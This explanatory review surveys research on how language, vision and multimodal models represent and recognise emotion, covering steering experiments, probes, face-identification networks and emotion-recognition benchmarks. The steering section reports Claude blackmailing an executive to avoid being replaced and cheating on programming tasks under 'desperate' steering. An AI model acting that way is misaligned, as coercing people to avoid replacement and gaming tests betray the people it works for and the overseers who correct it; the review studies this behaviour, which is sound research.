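The emotion vectors represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child in the middle of a calm conversation, they represent the child's fear. This differs from how a person feels after terrible news, when the sadness remains even while they read a cheerful sentence.

Sofroniew and colleagues therefore looked for a separate pattern that would record a character's emotion at every token, whether or not the emotion was relevant there. They generated dialogues in which an introduction gave one speaker one of 15 emotions. The speaker then showed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. They then trained a classifier to identify the emotion from Claude's internal activity during the speaker's turns. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

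| What the speaker did | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expressed the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hid it | 76.0% |
| Discussed a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Wrote a story | 76.0% |
| Discussed other people | 82.6% |

The classifier did well on the generated dialogues but badly outside them. When the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, its activity was weak everywhere, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. They concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues, and they did not claim to have found a lasting record.

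Researchers looked for hidden emotions in a language model by extracting vectors from dialogues in which speakers concealed what they felt. In one, Cameron needs money for medical bills and has missed a third promotion, but calmly tells a colleague that whoever got the job will do well. The "anger" vector responded to statements like "I am not angry" in situations where the speaker might be angry. When the researchers steered the model with these vectors, upset characters denied their feelings. The vectors tracked the act of covering up an emotion rather than the hidden emotion itself, so the researchers named them *emotion deflection* vectors.

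Claude may not need a lasting record of a person's emotions. Language models like it use *attention*, a mechanism that retrieves information from earlier tokens when it becomes useful. In one test, two versions of a user's message described an anniversary party in identical words, but one began by saying that the marriage had been going badly and the other that it had been going well. The later layers showed less happiness in the first version even during the identical words, and the difference was large just before the reply, so the information about the marriage was still having an effect. Sofroniew and colleagues note that a lasting record could also exist in a form their methods would miss, since those methods look for simple directions.

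### What post-training changed

The researchers compared Claude with an earlier version that had only learned to predict text. They applied the same vectors to both and took readings just before the assistant's reply. The readings were similar, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally charged ones.

Post-training made the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy" more active and those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" less active. The shift was similar across prompts (correlation 0.90). In one example, a user had dropped friends and family in favour of talking to Claude. The post-trained model raised a concern immediately, whereas the earlier version first said it was "honored by your trust".

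These changes mainly concern the assistant's tone, so they provide little evidence about whether post-training made Claude better or worse at working out what users feel. The comparison also depends on each vector meaning the same thing in both versions. Hollowell's work partly addresses this problem. He extracted new vectors from a model without post-training and found similar structure, though the model came from another company and he used stories that Claude had written.

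### Would word associations do as well?

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find the valence and arousal result surprising. They expected that a simple *static word embedding*, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone, might show similar structure. This kind of embedding gives each word one fixed list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. "Grief" and "funeral" get similar lists because they appear near similar words. The embedding cannot account for word order or context in a particular sentence.

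Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the idea with 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another model had written under the same ban on naming the emotion. He represented each story by the average of its words' lists, built emotion vectors by the original method, and tested them on stories about new topics. The vectors identified the right emotion out of 12 for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Vectors made from the emotion words alone were right for 28% to 33%.

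The ban on emotion words therefore rules out less than it seems to. A story about desperation can avoid the word and still mention an arrest, a lost job and a departed wife, which tend to appear near "desperate" in other texts. Hollowell found the same thing inside Gemma, where the list of numbers for each token already correlated at 0.48 with human valence ratings before the network had done any processing. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18, so most of the arousal structure came from later processing.

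The objection is a good reason not to treat the map of emotions as evidence of deep understanding, but it does not show that models have only word associations. An average of word lists is the same for "Ann is calm but Ben is furious" and "Ben is calm but Ann is furious", so it cannot connect emotions to people as Claude did. It also cannot handle the Tylenol prompts, as Barenholtz acknowledges. And a machine learned these word associations from text without any emotion labels. If they carry much of the information, then learning about emotions without being designed to is both easier and shallower than it looked.

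The same problem affects claims that models represent their users' characteristics. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) tested a classifier that used only short sequences of words and characters from the conversations. It scored 92% to 98%, and its difference from the probes was within the margin of error for every attribute.

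Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining room it fills:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that surface wording allows, and the ceiling is the best possible score. Suppose wording alone gives 96%, the probe gives 97%, and the ceiling is 100%. The probe has then covered only a quarter of the gap between floor and ceiling, and a small error in the floor could account for that gain. The conversations came from a model playing users with known attributes. It was instructed to make those attributes apparent, so the wording revealed them. Garg concludes that these accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" that the model represents its users.

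Like a probe for age or education, a probe for a user's frustration could be detecting little more than the wording. A better test would use conversations in which the wording doesn't match the feeling, as in the example of the cheerful user and the dangerous dose.

### What changes when researchers intervene

None of these objections to probe accuracy applies directly to steering, which tests what the model does with a pattern.

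In the study's largest steering experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues tested how emotion vectors affect Claude's preferences. They listed 64 activities, from explaining science simply to defrauding elderly people, and had Claude choose between every pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low. The researchers then added vectors while Claude read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the better a vector had predicted preferences, the more adding it changed them (a correlation of 0.85).

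Part of this effect may come from distortion, because the researchers added the vectors at a high strength, half the typical size of the network's activity. At a somewhat lower strength, the "blissful" vector led Claude to describe defrauding the elderly as "delightful and heartwarming". At higher strengths, Claude lost track of what it was choosing, so its choice did not show that it had come to like the activity.

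Much weaker steering also changed behaviour. In a simulated company, an early version of Claude learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the typical activity raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0%. The same vector had been active while Claude read the executive's message begging a colleague to keep the affair private. A representation that responds to a person's desperation can therefore also affect the assistant's behaviour.

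The word-association objection also applies to steering. Sun and colleagues found that changing arousal inside a model affected how often it refused requests. They suggest this is because the words people use in refusals tend to be negative and low in arousal, so steering towards that region makes those words more probable. This explanation fits less well with another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, which gave Claude programming tasks it could pass only by cheating. Steering with the "desperate" vector made Claude cheat far more often, and the example they print contains no visibly desperate language.

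The findings that rest on intervention are the effects on preferences, blackmail and cheating, the effects of the "other speaker" vectors, and Tak and colleagues' changes to appraisals. Most of the other findings, including the map of emotions and the separation of speakers, show what information a model contains. Only the "other speaker" replies bear directly on a person in conversation with the model, and they are the least tested. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues steered a model, so their replications do not cover any of the intervention effects.

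### The dispute over "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has *functional emotions*. By this they mean that internal representations of emotion concepts drive behaviour modelled on how people act under an emotion. They do not claim that Claude feels anything.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think the term is still too strong. They argue that emotions in people and animals both interpret a situation in light of a person's concerns and reorganise how the person thinks and acts. When someone is frightened, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster, and their body prepares to run. These changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross find no such reorganisation in Claude, whose vectors alter the output much as any other feature of the context would.

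They also point out that the brain does not seem to have one consistent signature for each emotion. Brain activity varies between people and occasions, so having a single stable vector for fear makes Claude less like a frightened person. They think the study found representations of emotion *concepts*, like the one a person uses to understand the word "fear".

The second point is persuasive about whether Claude has emotions, but it doesn't count against the claim that Claude represents other people's. An observer needs such concepts to work out that a friend is afraid. The first point depends on what counts as reorganisation. Goldenberg and Gross are right that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but how much attention each part of the text gets depends on the activity inside the network. An emotion vector could in principle change those weights. They say that evidence of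 sustained changes in attention, processing speed and kinds of response would change their minds, and researchers could measure the changes in attention now.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that models have a "limited but genuine" functional organisation of emotion, because their representations of it are structured and affect behaviour. It also argues that this does not amount to a lasting emotional character.

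## Do systems trained on images and video also learn emotion unasked?

Photographs of faces seldom come with the written accounts of feelings that language models learn from. A network that learned about expressions from photographs labelled only with people's names would be closer than a language model to Clever Hans, the horse that had only people's movements to learn from.

### Why a face-identification network might keep expressions

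A smile doesn't indicate who someone is, so one might expect a network that identifies people to discard information about expression. Psychologists long held a similar view of the brain, in which one pathway handles identity and ignores expression while another does the reverse.

The trouble is that expressions change the same features that distinguish people. Suppose a network measures the width of a mouth:

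measured width = resting width + stretch from smiling

A mouth that measures 60 mm across may be 60 mm wide at rest, or 50 mm wide at rest and stretched by a smile. Only the resting width helps to identify the person, so the network has to estimate how much the expression has stretched the mouth. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Challenging the Classical View*, that an image mixes identity and expression, and that separating out one helps to separate out the other.

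A less interesting possibility is that the network relies on features that smiling barely changes, such as the distance between the eyes. Information about expression might then remain only because training doesn't penalise keeping it.

A network trained to identify faces can also retain information about their expressions. In *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, Colón, Castillo and O'Toole (2021) tested a network that had learned to identify people from 5.7 million images. They gave it photographs of 58 actors, each posing seven expressions from five angles, and trained a simple classifier to read the expression from the 512 numbers the network produced for each photograph. They always tested the classifier on an actor and a camera angle that were not in its training data. Its accuracy ranged from 76.8% for happy faces to 42.0% for fearful ones,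 compared with 14.3% for guessing. People also tend to find happiness easiest to recognise and fear hardest.

Schwartz and colleagues tested whether information about expression is just left over from the input image, in which case it should fade as a network processes the image. They trained small networks on 28,709 photographs to tell 1,503 celebrities apart, then read expressions from successive stages of each network, using the same collection of posed photographs and an unfamiliar angle. Accuracy rose from 17.6% at the first stage to 44.4% at the last, so learning to identify people had made expressions easier to read. The directions in the network's activity that separated people also became closer to perpendicular to those that separated expressions, as expected from the untangling argument.

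But Schwartz and colleagues also trained a network to classify types of land, using no photographs of faces. Its last stage reached 33.0%, compared with 16.5% for an untrained network. Training that had nothing to do with faces therefore accounted for more than half of what identity training added (16 of 28 percentage points), and the argument about mouths can explain only the rest.

### Do the networks make human mistakes?

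In *Emerged human-like facial expression representation in a deep convolutional neural network*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) looked for individual units that responded to expression. They showed images of 104 people posing six expressions to VGG-Face, a network trained on more than two million photographs to identify 2,622 people. They called a unit *expression-selective* if its activity varied with the expression but not with the person. Of the 100,352 units in one late layer, 1,259 (1.25%) were expression-selective.

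That count is weak evidence by itself. The statistical threshold was 0.01, so about 1% of units with no connection to expression would pass by chance. Selective units also appear in untrained networks. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that networks with random connections had, on average, 250 units in one layer that responded more to faces than to other images.

A classifier that used the units to identify expressions scored 76.8% on the original photographs, where guessing would give 16.7%. That score was probably inflated, because the researchers had picked the units using the same photographs. When tested on new faces, the classifier scored 67.9% on a second set of posed photographs, compared with 73.5% for students. On 4,800 photographs from everyday settings, it scored 29.6%, compared with 46.8% for students.

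Zhou and colleagues then repeated the search in two networks of almost identical design, one trained to classify 1,000 kinds of object and the other untrained, with random connections. Expression-selective units made up 0.83% of the trained network and 0.64% of the untrained one, and both networks did slightly better than chance on the everyday photographs. The table shows these results beside those of Schwartz and colleagues. The two studies used different tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

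| What the network learned | Zhou and colleagues, everyday photographs | Schwartz and colleagues, posed photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| Objects or land types | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Who people are | 29.6% | 44.4% |
| Expressions | not tested | 53.4% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 14.3% |

The three networks differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made. People confuse some expressions more than others, mistaking fear for surprise or disgust for anger, for example, and VGG-Face made similar mistakes. Its pattern of errors correlated with the students' at 0.27 on the everyday photographs and 0.48 on the posed ones. For the other two networks, the correlation on the everyday photographs was about zero.

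People also see expressions in categories. If a photograph of a happy face changes gradually into an angry one, viewers keep seeing happiness for a while and then switch quite abruptly to anger. Zhou and colleagues made 201-step blends for seven pairs of expressions. With VGG-Face, the classifier switched abruptly for all seven pairs. With the other networks, its answers mostly changed in proportion to the blend, as they would if the units were measuring shapes.

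They conclude that human-like perception of expressions requires experience of identifying faces. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because VGG-Face differed from the object network in both its task and its training pictures. The cause could be seeing millions of faces, whatever the network was trained to do with them. Testing a network trained to estimate people's ages would help to settle this.

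All of this evidence concerns facial expressions, most of them posed, and a network can learn what a frightened face looks like without learning anything about fear.

### Emotion or visual content?

A picture can also be emotional because of what it depicts. In *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024) studied VGG-16, an object-recognition network trained on 1.2 million photographs. They used two collections of pictures that psychologists use to provoke feelings, sorted the pictures into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant by viewers' ratings, and removed the colour.

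The researchers treated each of the network's visual filters as a neuron and averaged its response over the whole picture. They then calculated how far each neuron's average response to one class, say unpleasant pictures, exceeded its average response to the other two, relative to how much its responses varied. They discarded the least selective fifth and kept only neurons that responded most selectively to the same class in both collections. More neurons passed than expected by chance, especially in the deeper layers. In an untrained copy of the network, selectivity was generally low and did not increase with depth, and fewer neurons passed from the fifth layer onward. Learning to recognise objects had therefore contributed to the selectivity.

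To find out whether the selective neurons mattered, the researchers replaced the network's last layer with one trained to separate, for example, unpleasant pictures from all others, and kept the rest of the network fixed. They then silenced or amplified the selective neurons in one layer at a time. The F1 scores below are for the first collection, in the layer where each change had the largest effect. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

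| Class to recognise | Unaltered | Neurons amplified | Neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Neutral | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Unpleasant | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Silencing the same number of random neurons changed almost nothing, and amplifying random neurons either improved performance slightly or made it worse. The new layer clearly depended on information from the selective neurons. But the researchers had trained that layer to sort pictures by emotional class, so it would learn to rely on any neurons that responded differently to those classes. The test does not show that VGG-16 used anything like emotion when recognising objects.

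It also does not show that the neurons represent emotion. If unpleasant pictures often contain snakes and pleasant ones puppies, a snake detector will look like an unpleasantness detector. Liu, Bo and colleagues tested for such confounds and found that simple visual properties, such as the layout of edges, could not separate the emotional classes. When they grouped the pictures by the objects in them, the neurons responded more strongly to emotional class than to object. They call this analysis preliminary because some groups were small, and they could not rule out the influence of faces or of living things in general.

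A cleaner test would use photographs of the same object that evoke different feelings, such as a dog asleep and the same dog baring its teeth. A neuron that distinguished them might still be detecting teeth rather than emotion. This distinction matters less for prediction as a system detects more of the things people find unpleasant, because it can eventually predict their ratings well from those things alone. It still matters when the feeling depends on something outside the image, as when a traffic jam enrages only the driver who is late.

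### Twelve million odd-one-out choices

More recent *multimodal* models combine vision with language, so researchers can ask them about what they are shown. Romeo and Testolin (2025), in *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes*, found that such models rated emotional pictures much as people do, without being trained specifically for the task. However, a model asked for a rating may only be repeating associations with the emotion words in the question.

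In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by asking models for comparisons. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version on 4 December 2026. The study used 2,180 video clips, averaging about five seconds, which earlier researchers had chosen to evoke 34 kinds of emotion. In each trial, a model received three clips and picked the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. Qwen2-VL, a model that takes video, made 7.1 million choices. Llama 3.1, a text-only model, made 5.5 million from written descriptions of the clips.

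The researchers then gave every clip *i* a list of 30 numbers, *x*ᵢ, none of them negative, and adjusted the numbers to predict the choices. The predicted probability that a model pairs clips *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

*P*(*i* and *j* pair) = exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ·*x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ·*x*ₖ)]

Take three clips like those in the study, with two invented numbers each instead of 30.

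| Clip | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A dog plays in a pool | 2 | 0 |
| A child goes down a slide | 1 | 0.5 |
| A car crashes | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives 2 for the dog and the child, 1 for the child and the crash, and 0 for the dog and the crash. The exponentials of these sums are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the crash should be the odd one out 67% of the time, the dog 24% and the child 9%. If the model picks the crash, the procedure changes the numbers to make that choice more probable. A penalty on large values pushes most of the numbers towards zero. The researchers don't specify what any number means. After millions of choices, they compare each number with human ratings of the clips, and might find that the first tracks amusement and the second fear.

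The results looked a lot like a map of human emotion. Clips that people had put in the same category clustered together, and the clusters blended gradually into each other, with valence declining from amusement to fear, for example. Many of the 30 numbers related to both an emotion category and a scale such as valence. Du and colleagues counted a number as interpretable if it correlated above 0.1 with any of 48 human ratings, which is a lenient threshold. The models' maps were simpler than human ones. Between one and four numbers per clip were enough to preserve nearly all the accuracy in predicting Qwen2-VL's choices, compared with six to ten for maps based on people's ratings.

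In the preprint, the researchers simulated the "human" choices from those ratings. The published study added choices made by real people. According to the Chinese news report *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-based life?"; 赵, 2026), 100 volunteers made about 30,000 valid choices, which the researchers compared with those of 17 models.

The researchers also compared the maps with brain scans of five people who had watched the clips. In the preprint, Qwen2-VL's map matched patterns of brain activity better than maps based on human ratings did. This may have had little to do with emotion, because the model processed the video itself and some of the brain areas where its advantage was largest handle vision and motion. Zhao reports that in the published version, the match persisted after the researchers removed the influence of visual content, motion and general meaning, and that in areas involved in social thinking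 the model's map predicted activity as well as human ratings or better. The title also changed, from a claim to reveal the brain's geometry of emotion "more accurately than human self-reports" to the more cautious *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion*.

### How spontaneous was it?

Xinhua's *Researchers find multimodal large language models spontaneously form human-like "emotion maps"* (2026) repeats the researchers' word "spontaneously". The word is accurate in one sense, because the researchers didn't give the models a list of emotions to choose from or tell them to consider valence or arousal.

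But the preprint's prompt told Qwen2-VL to play "an expert in analyzing the emotions conveyed in videos", to describe its emotional response to each clip before choosing, and to judge by emotional tone. The model therefore chose after putting the clips' emotional effects into words it had learned from people. The experiment shows how the model arranges clips when asked about emotion, but not whether it would arrange them that way unprompted. Researchers could test that by asking only "which clip is different?" or by examining the model's internal activity while it describes the clips for an unrelated purpose.

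Llama never received a frame of video, yet its map sorted the clips into human categories about as well as Qwen2-VL's did, which suggests that language contributed a lot. Du and colleagues emphasise that Qwen2-VL separated romance from sexual desire where Llama did not, and that its map matched the brain scans better. They take these differences as evidence that learning from images matters. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the two models came from different companies and differed tenfold in size, and a written description of a clip leaves out much of what a viewer sees.

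### Categories and single clips

The average map can look right even if a model is often wrong about particular clips. Asanuma, Koide-Majima and colleagues (2025) assessed the map and the individual clips separately in *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips*. They asked Google's Gemini to estimate viewers' ratings of how strongly they felt each of 80 emotions in response to 550 clips.

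Human agreement about individual clips is a modest standard for a model to meet. When the researchers split the viewers' ratings into two groups, the groups' emotion profiles for a given clip correlated at only 0.31 on average. But the groups agreed closely about which clips resembled each other, with a correlation of 0.86, because individual quirks largely cancel out across the relationships among hundreds of clips.

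Gemini's profiles correlated with the viewers' at 0.37 per clip. Gemini was probably compared with the average of all the viewers, which is less noisy than the average of half of them, so the result does not show that Gemini is a better judge than people.

In a harder test, the researchers hid the clips' identities and tried to align two maps using only the distances within each, as one might match two unlabelled maps of the same country by the spacing of the towns. Between the two groups of viewers, 16% of clips were matched to themselves, compared with 0.2% by chance, and 66% were matched to the correct one of ten categories. Gemini's map also aligned well with the human one by category but less well by single clip. In the paper's illustration, a dog may be matched to a cat, which is in the right category, joy, but is the wrong clip. Asanuma and colleagues conclude that current models capture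 the broad structure of what people feel when watching videos but miss finer distinctions.

### Shared neurons for voices and faces

In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether three models that accept both sound and images recognise emotion in voices and faces by separate routes or through something shared. They gave each model recordings and photographs and asked it to choose between anger, fear, happiness, sadness and neutral. For each emotion, they found the neurons that were active more often for it than for any other and kept the top 0.5%. They did this separately for speech and for faces, then tested the neurons on new examples.

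The effects were largest in Gemma-4-12B, a Google model. It normally classified 60.5% of the faces correctly. Silencing the neurons for an emotion cut the model's accuracy on faces showing that emotion to 34.7% on average, while accuracy on the other faces rose slightly, to 63.0%. Silencing random neurons made almost no difference. Amplifying an emotion's neurons by 50% raised accuracy on matching faces to 76.9% but lowered it on the rest to 55.9%. Part of that gain may have come from the model naming the amplified emotion more often, whether or not it was right.

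The sets of neurons for speech and faces overlapped only a little, but they overlapped more for the same emotion than for different ones. When the researchers silenced the neurons they had found with angry voices, the model became worse at recognising angry faces in particular. The general pattern held across emotions, whether the silenced neurons had been found with speech or with faces, so recognising emotion in the two depends partly on the same components.

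These components are in the part of the model that produces text, so faces and voices may each be connected to a concept of anger that the model learned from language. That would fit the odd-one-out study, where a model without vision produced much the same categories. Zhao, Sun and colleagues randomised the order of the answers and had the model reply with a letter, so the neurons were not simply producing the word "anger". But the options still named the emotions, and the experiment did not trace how the neurons developed. General-purpose models may well have been trained on labelled emotional faces and voices. It is much clearer that nobody trained VGG-Face to recognise expressions, though it probably recognises them less well than any of these models.

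## How accurately do current systems read emotion?

A model can contain neurons that respond to anger and still often fail to detect when someone is angry. Current systems' accuracy depends heavily on the test. On multiple-choice questions about written situations, language models score much higher than the average person. On video of real conversations, the best general-purpose model scored about 41 out of 100 at detecting signals such as hesitation and frustration, about the same as individual trained people.

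### Written scenarios

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave six language models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people (*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, 2025). The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people.

Two of the tests measure how well someone understands emotions. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer is relief. The other three measure how well someone manages their own or another person's emotions. In an example from the University of Geneva's press release about the study, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a colleague steals Michael's idea and gets the credit. Michael can argue with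 the colleague, talk to his superior, resent it silently or steal an idea back. The best answer is to talk to his superior.

The answers to the Alfonso test come from appraisal theory, and those to the other tests come from experts or other psychological theories. A high score therefore shows that a model's answers match psychologists' views of how people typically react. The human scores come from the tests' original validation studies, and some are from undergraduates, over whom a model trained on a great deal of psychology has an advantage. The questions for at least three of the tests are online, so they may have been in the models' training data.

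Memorised answers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new questions and answers for each test, and 467 people took both the new versions and the originals. The two versions were equally difficult, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other (correlation 0.46). However, ChatGPT-4 had the original questions to imitate.

Newer models do not consistently score higher on the Alfonso test. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on it after removing nine questions whose answers might reasonably depend on a person's background. Scores ranged from 55% for a small Microsoft model to 91% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Llama 4 Maverick scored 79%, while Llama 3.2 90B, an older model from the same family, scored 85%.

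Models score lower on newer and evidently harder questions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on expert-written items in English and Chinese. Accuracy in recognising and reasoning about emotions ranged from 40% to 57% in English and from 47% to 64% in Chinese. The models did worst on emotions that a character did not show openly, and none exceeded 38% on these in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without offering any improvements, and the colleague asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models chose "grievance", but the correct answer was "aversion/dissatisfaction".

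The colleague could easily feel both, so this item partly tests whether a model chooses the same word as the people who wrote it. GPT-5 identified 58% of the hidden emotions in Chinese but only 32% in English, although the items were supposed to be the same in both languages.

### The effect of a user profile

Many assistants keep notes about their users and consult them when answering. Fang and colleagues tested whether such notes change a model's judgements about somebody else. They wrote 30 pairs of user profiles, each with one privileged and one disadvantaged user, and placed a profile in the model's instructions before it took the Alfonso test. In their illustration, Kevin gets an unexpected promotion, and the correct answer is joy. The model answers "pride" when given the privileged user's profile and "relief" when given the disadvantaged user's. Kevin is a fictional character, so neither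 profile should affect the answer.

| Model | No profile | Privileged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Adding a profile significantly changed the scores of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. For Claude and Llama, most of the loss came from having any profile at all, and scores for the two kinds of user differed by less than three points. Fang and colleagues read the written reasoning behind wrong answers and found that most models had given the profile too much weight.

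Fang and colleagues measured only the harm from irrelevant profile information. They removed questions where the profile could help, as when knowing that a driver is late for an appointment helps predict how that driver will react to a traffic jam. Their results therefore do not show that profiles make models worse at understanding the users themselves.

### How a purpose-built recogniser works

Engineers usually build an emotion recogniser in four steps. People label thousands of short clips with emotions. Software then turns each channel (the sound, the words and the picture) into a list of numbers called *features*. A *fusion* step combines the lists, and a classifier uses the result to give each emotion a probability. In a simple version,

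*p*(emotion | clip) = softmax(**W**[*a*, *t*, *v*] + **b**)

where *a*, *t* and *v* are the features of the audio, text and video joined end to end, and softmax turns the classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights **W** and **b** to make the labelled emotion more probable. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models*, describe how the field has changed over two decades. Engineers first designed the features by hand, then trained networks to find them, and now often adapt a large language model to do the whole job.

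The simplest way to score a recogniser is *accuracy*, the share of clips it gets right, but accuracy can mislead when some emotions are rare. Suppose 90 of 100 clips are neutral and 10 show fear. A program that always answers "neutral" is 90% accurate but never finds fear. The *F1 score* for fear reveals this failure because it combines *precision*, the share of the program's "fear" answers that are right, with *recall*, the share of fearful clips that it finds.

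F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a second program labels eight clips as fearful and is right about six, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67. The useless program's F1 for fear is 0. The two programs differ much less in accuracy, at 94% and 90%. When a test covers several emotions, researchers average the F1 scores for each emotion.

*VocalAffectBench* (2026) reports tests of six audio systems on 280 voice recordings. The best system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got 44.3% of the recordings right. The systems answered "neutral" far too often. When they answered "fearful" they were right 78% of the time, but they found only 15% of the fearful recordings, for an F1 of about 0.25.

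A recogniser can also do well on one task and badly on a closely related one. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to identify the emotion of a person listening to someone else speak. The organisers trained their own recognisers on 9,395 clips of people speaking, with six labels such as anger and worry. The two versions that combined all three channels had average F1 scores of 81% and 82% on speakers they had not trained on, but 57% and 55% on 574 listeners.

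Listeners may show less emotion than speakers, but the step that combined the channels also hurt recognition. Voice was the most useful single channel for speakers, with an F1 of 77%, but it gave only 35% for listeners because the voice in the clip belonged to the other person. A recogniser that used only the picture reached 59% on listeners, slightly better than the ones that used every channel. These systems were only baselines for competitors to beat.

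### General-purpose models on voice and video

Four tests from 2026 set general-purpose models different tasks:

- Ravi, Bargum and colleagues (2026), in *Social Signal Bench*, had models detect ten signals, such as interest, hesitation and frustration, in short clips of conversations.
- Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, had them choose between seven emotions in 2,000 clips, many with a degraded face, no sound or no picture.
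- Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *E3mo-Bench*, asked yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the emotions people express in one video or in a pair of videos.
- Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FriendBench*, showed 20 seconds of two people talking and asked whether the pair already knew each other.

The table shows the best general-purpose model on each test. The last test is about knowing someone, which is not an emotion, but its answer is a matter of fact.

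| Test | Measure | Best model | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravi and colleagues, video | Modified F1 | 40.9 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 38.9 (average trained rater, on some of the clips) |
| Jia and colleagues | F1 | 46.6 (Gemini 3.1 Flash) | 26.2 (weakest model, GPT-5.4 nano) |
| Gao and colleagues, one video | Accuracy | 70.4% (GPT-5.4) | 40.2% (guessing) |
| Gao and colleagues, two videos | Accuracy | 54.9% (InternVL3-8B) | 40.0% (guessing) |
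| Girard and colleagues, video with sound | Accuracy | 66.7% (a Gemini model) | 60.9% (average person), 71.9% (majority vote of people) |

Ravi and colleagues modified F1 because people often disagree about social signals. A prediction earns 0.66 of the credit if it is closely related to the right signal and 0.33 if more distantly related. Signals also count for more when more raters marked them or were more confident. Suppose a clip shows uncertainty, with a weight of 0.9, and hesitation, with a weight of 0.6. A model that answers only "hesitation" scores 0.57. One that answers "hesitation" and "confusion" scores 0.80, because confusion is close to uncertainty. Ordinary F1 would reverse the ranking, scoring the two answers 0.67 and 0.50.

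The low human score on this test shows how ambiguous the clips are. The researchers set the correct answers by pooling the judgements of at least three raters, who saw the surrounding conversation. The people who took the test saw only the clip, and when it contained no signal, they reported a signal more than half the time. A model that scores 41 may therefore be about as good as one trained person working from the same clip.

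The other scores also have limitations. Jia and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models, so their results probably understate what larger ones can do. The results also don't show clearly which channels matter. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored higher on clips without sound (F1 of 51.3) than on intact clips (44.8), apparently because each condition used different clips. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 may have had an advantage because it had helped draft the emotion labels that people then checked.

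Girard and colleagues made the most careful comparison with people, asking 26 models and about 280 people to judge whether the people in each of the same 96 pairs were strangers or knew each other. From transcripts alone, neither people nor models did better than chance. Sound helped both. Adding the picture raised the average person's accuracy from 56.3% to 60.9%, but the best model's accuracy was 66.7% with or without it. That model also leaned heavily towards answering "strangers", correctly identifying 92% of the strangers but only 42% of the pairs who knew each other, whereas people were about equally good at both. With only 96 pairs, the difference between the best model and the majority vote could be due to chance.

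Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Audio and Video Mislead*, found a similar pattern in three small open models. They gave the models transcripts of conversations from a television series and from sessions with actors, either alone or with sound, video or both. Adding sound improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset, significantly in four. Adding video improved it in only two. One model scored 36.6% on the television dialogue with text alone, 40.7% with sound added, and 36.6% again with both sound and video.

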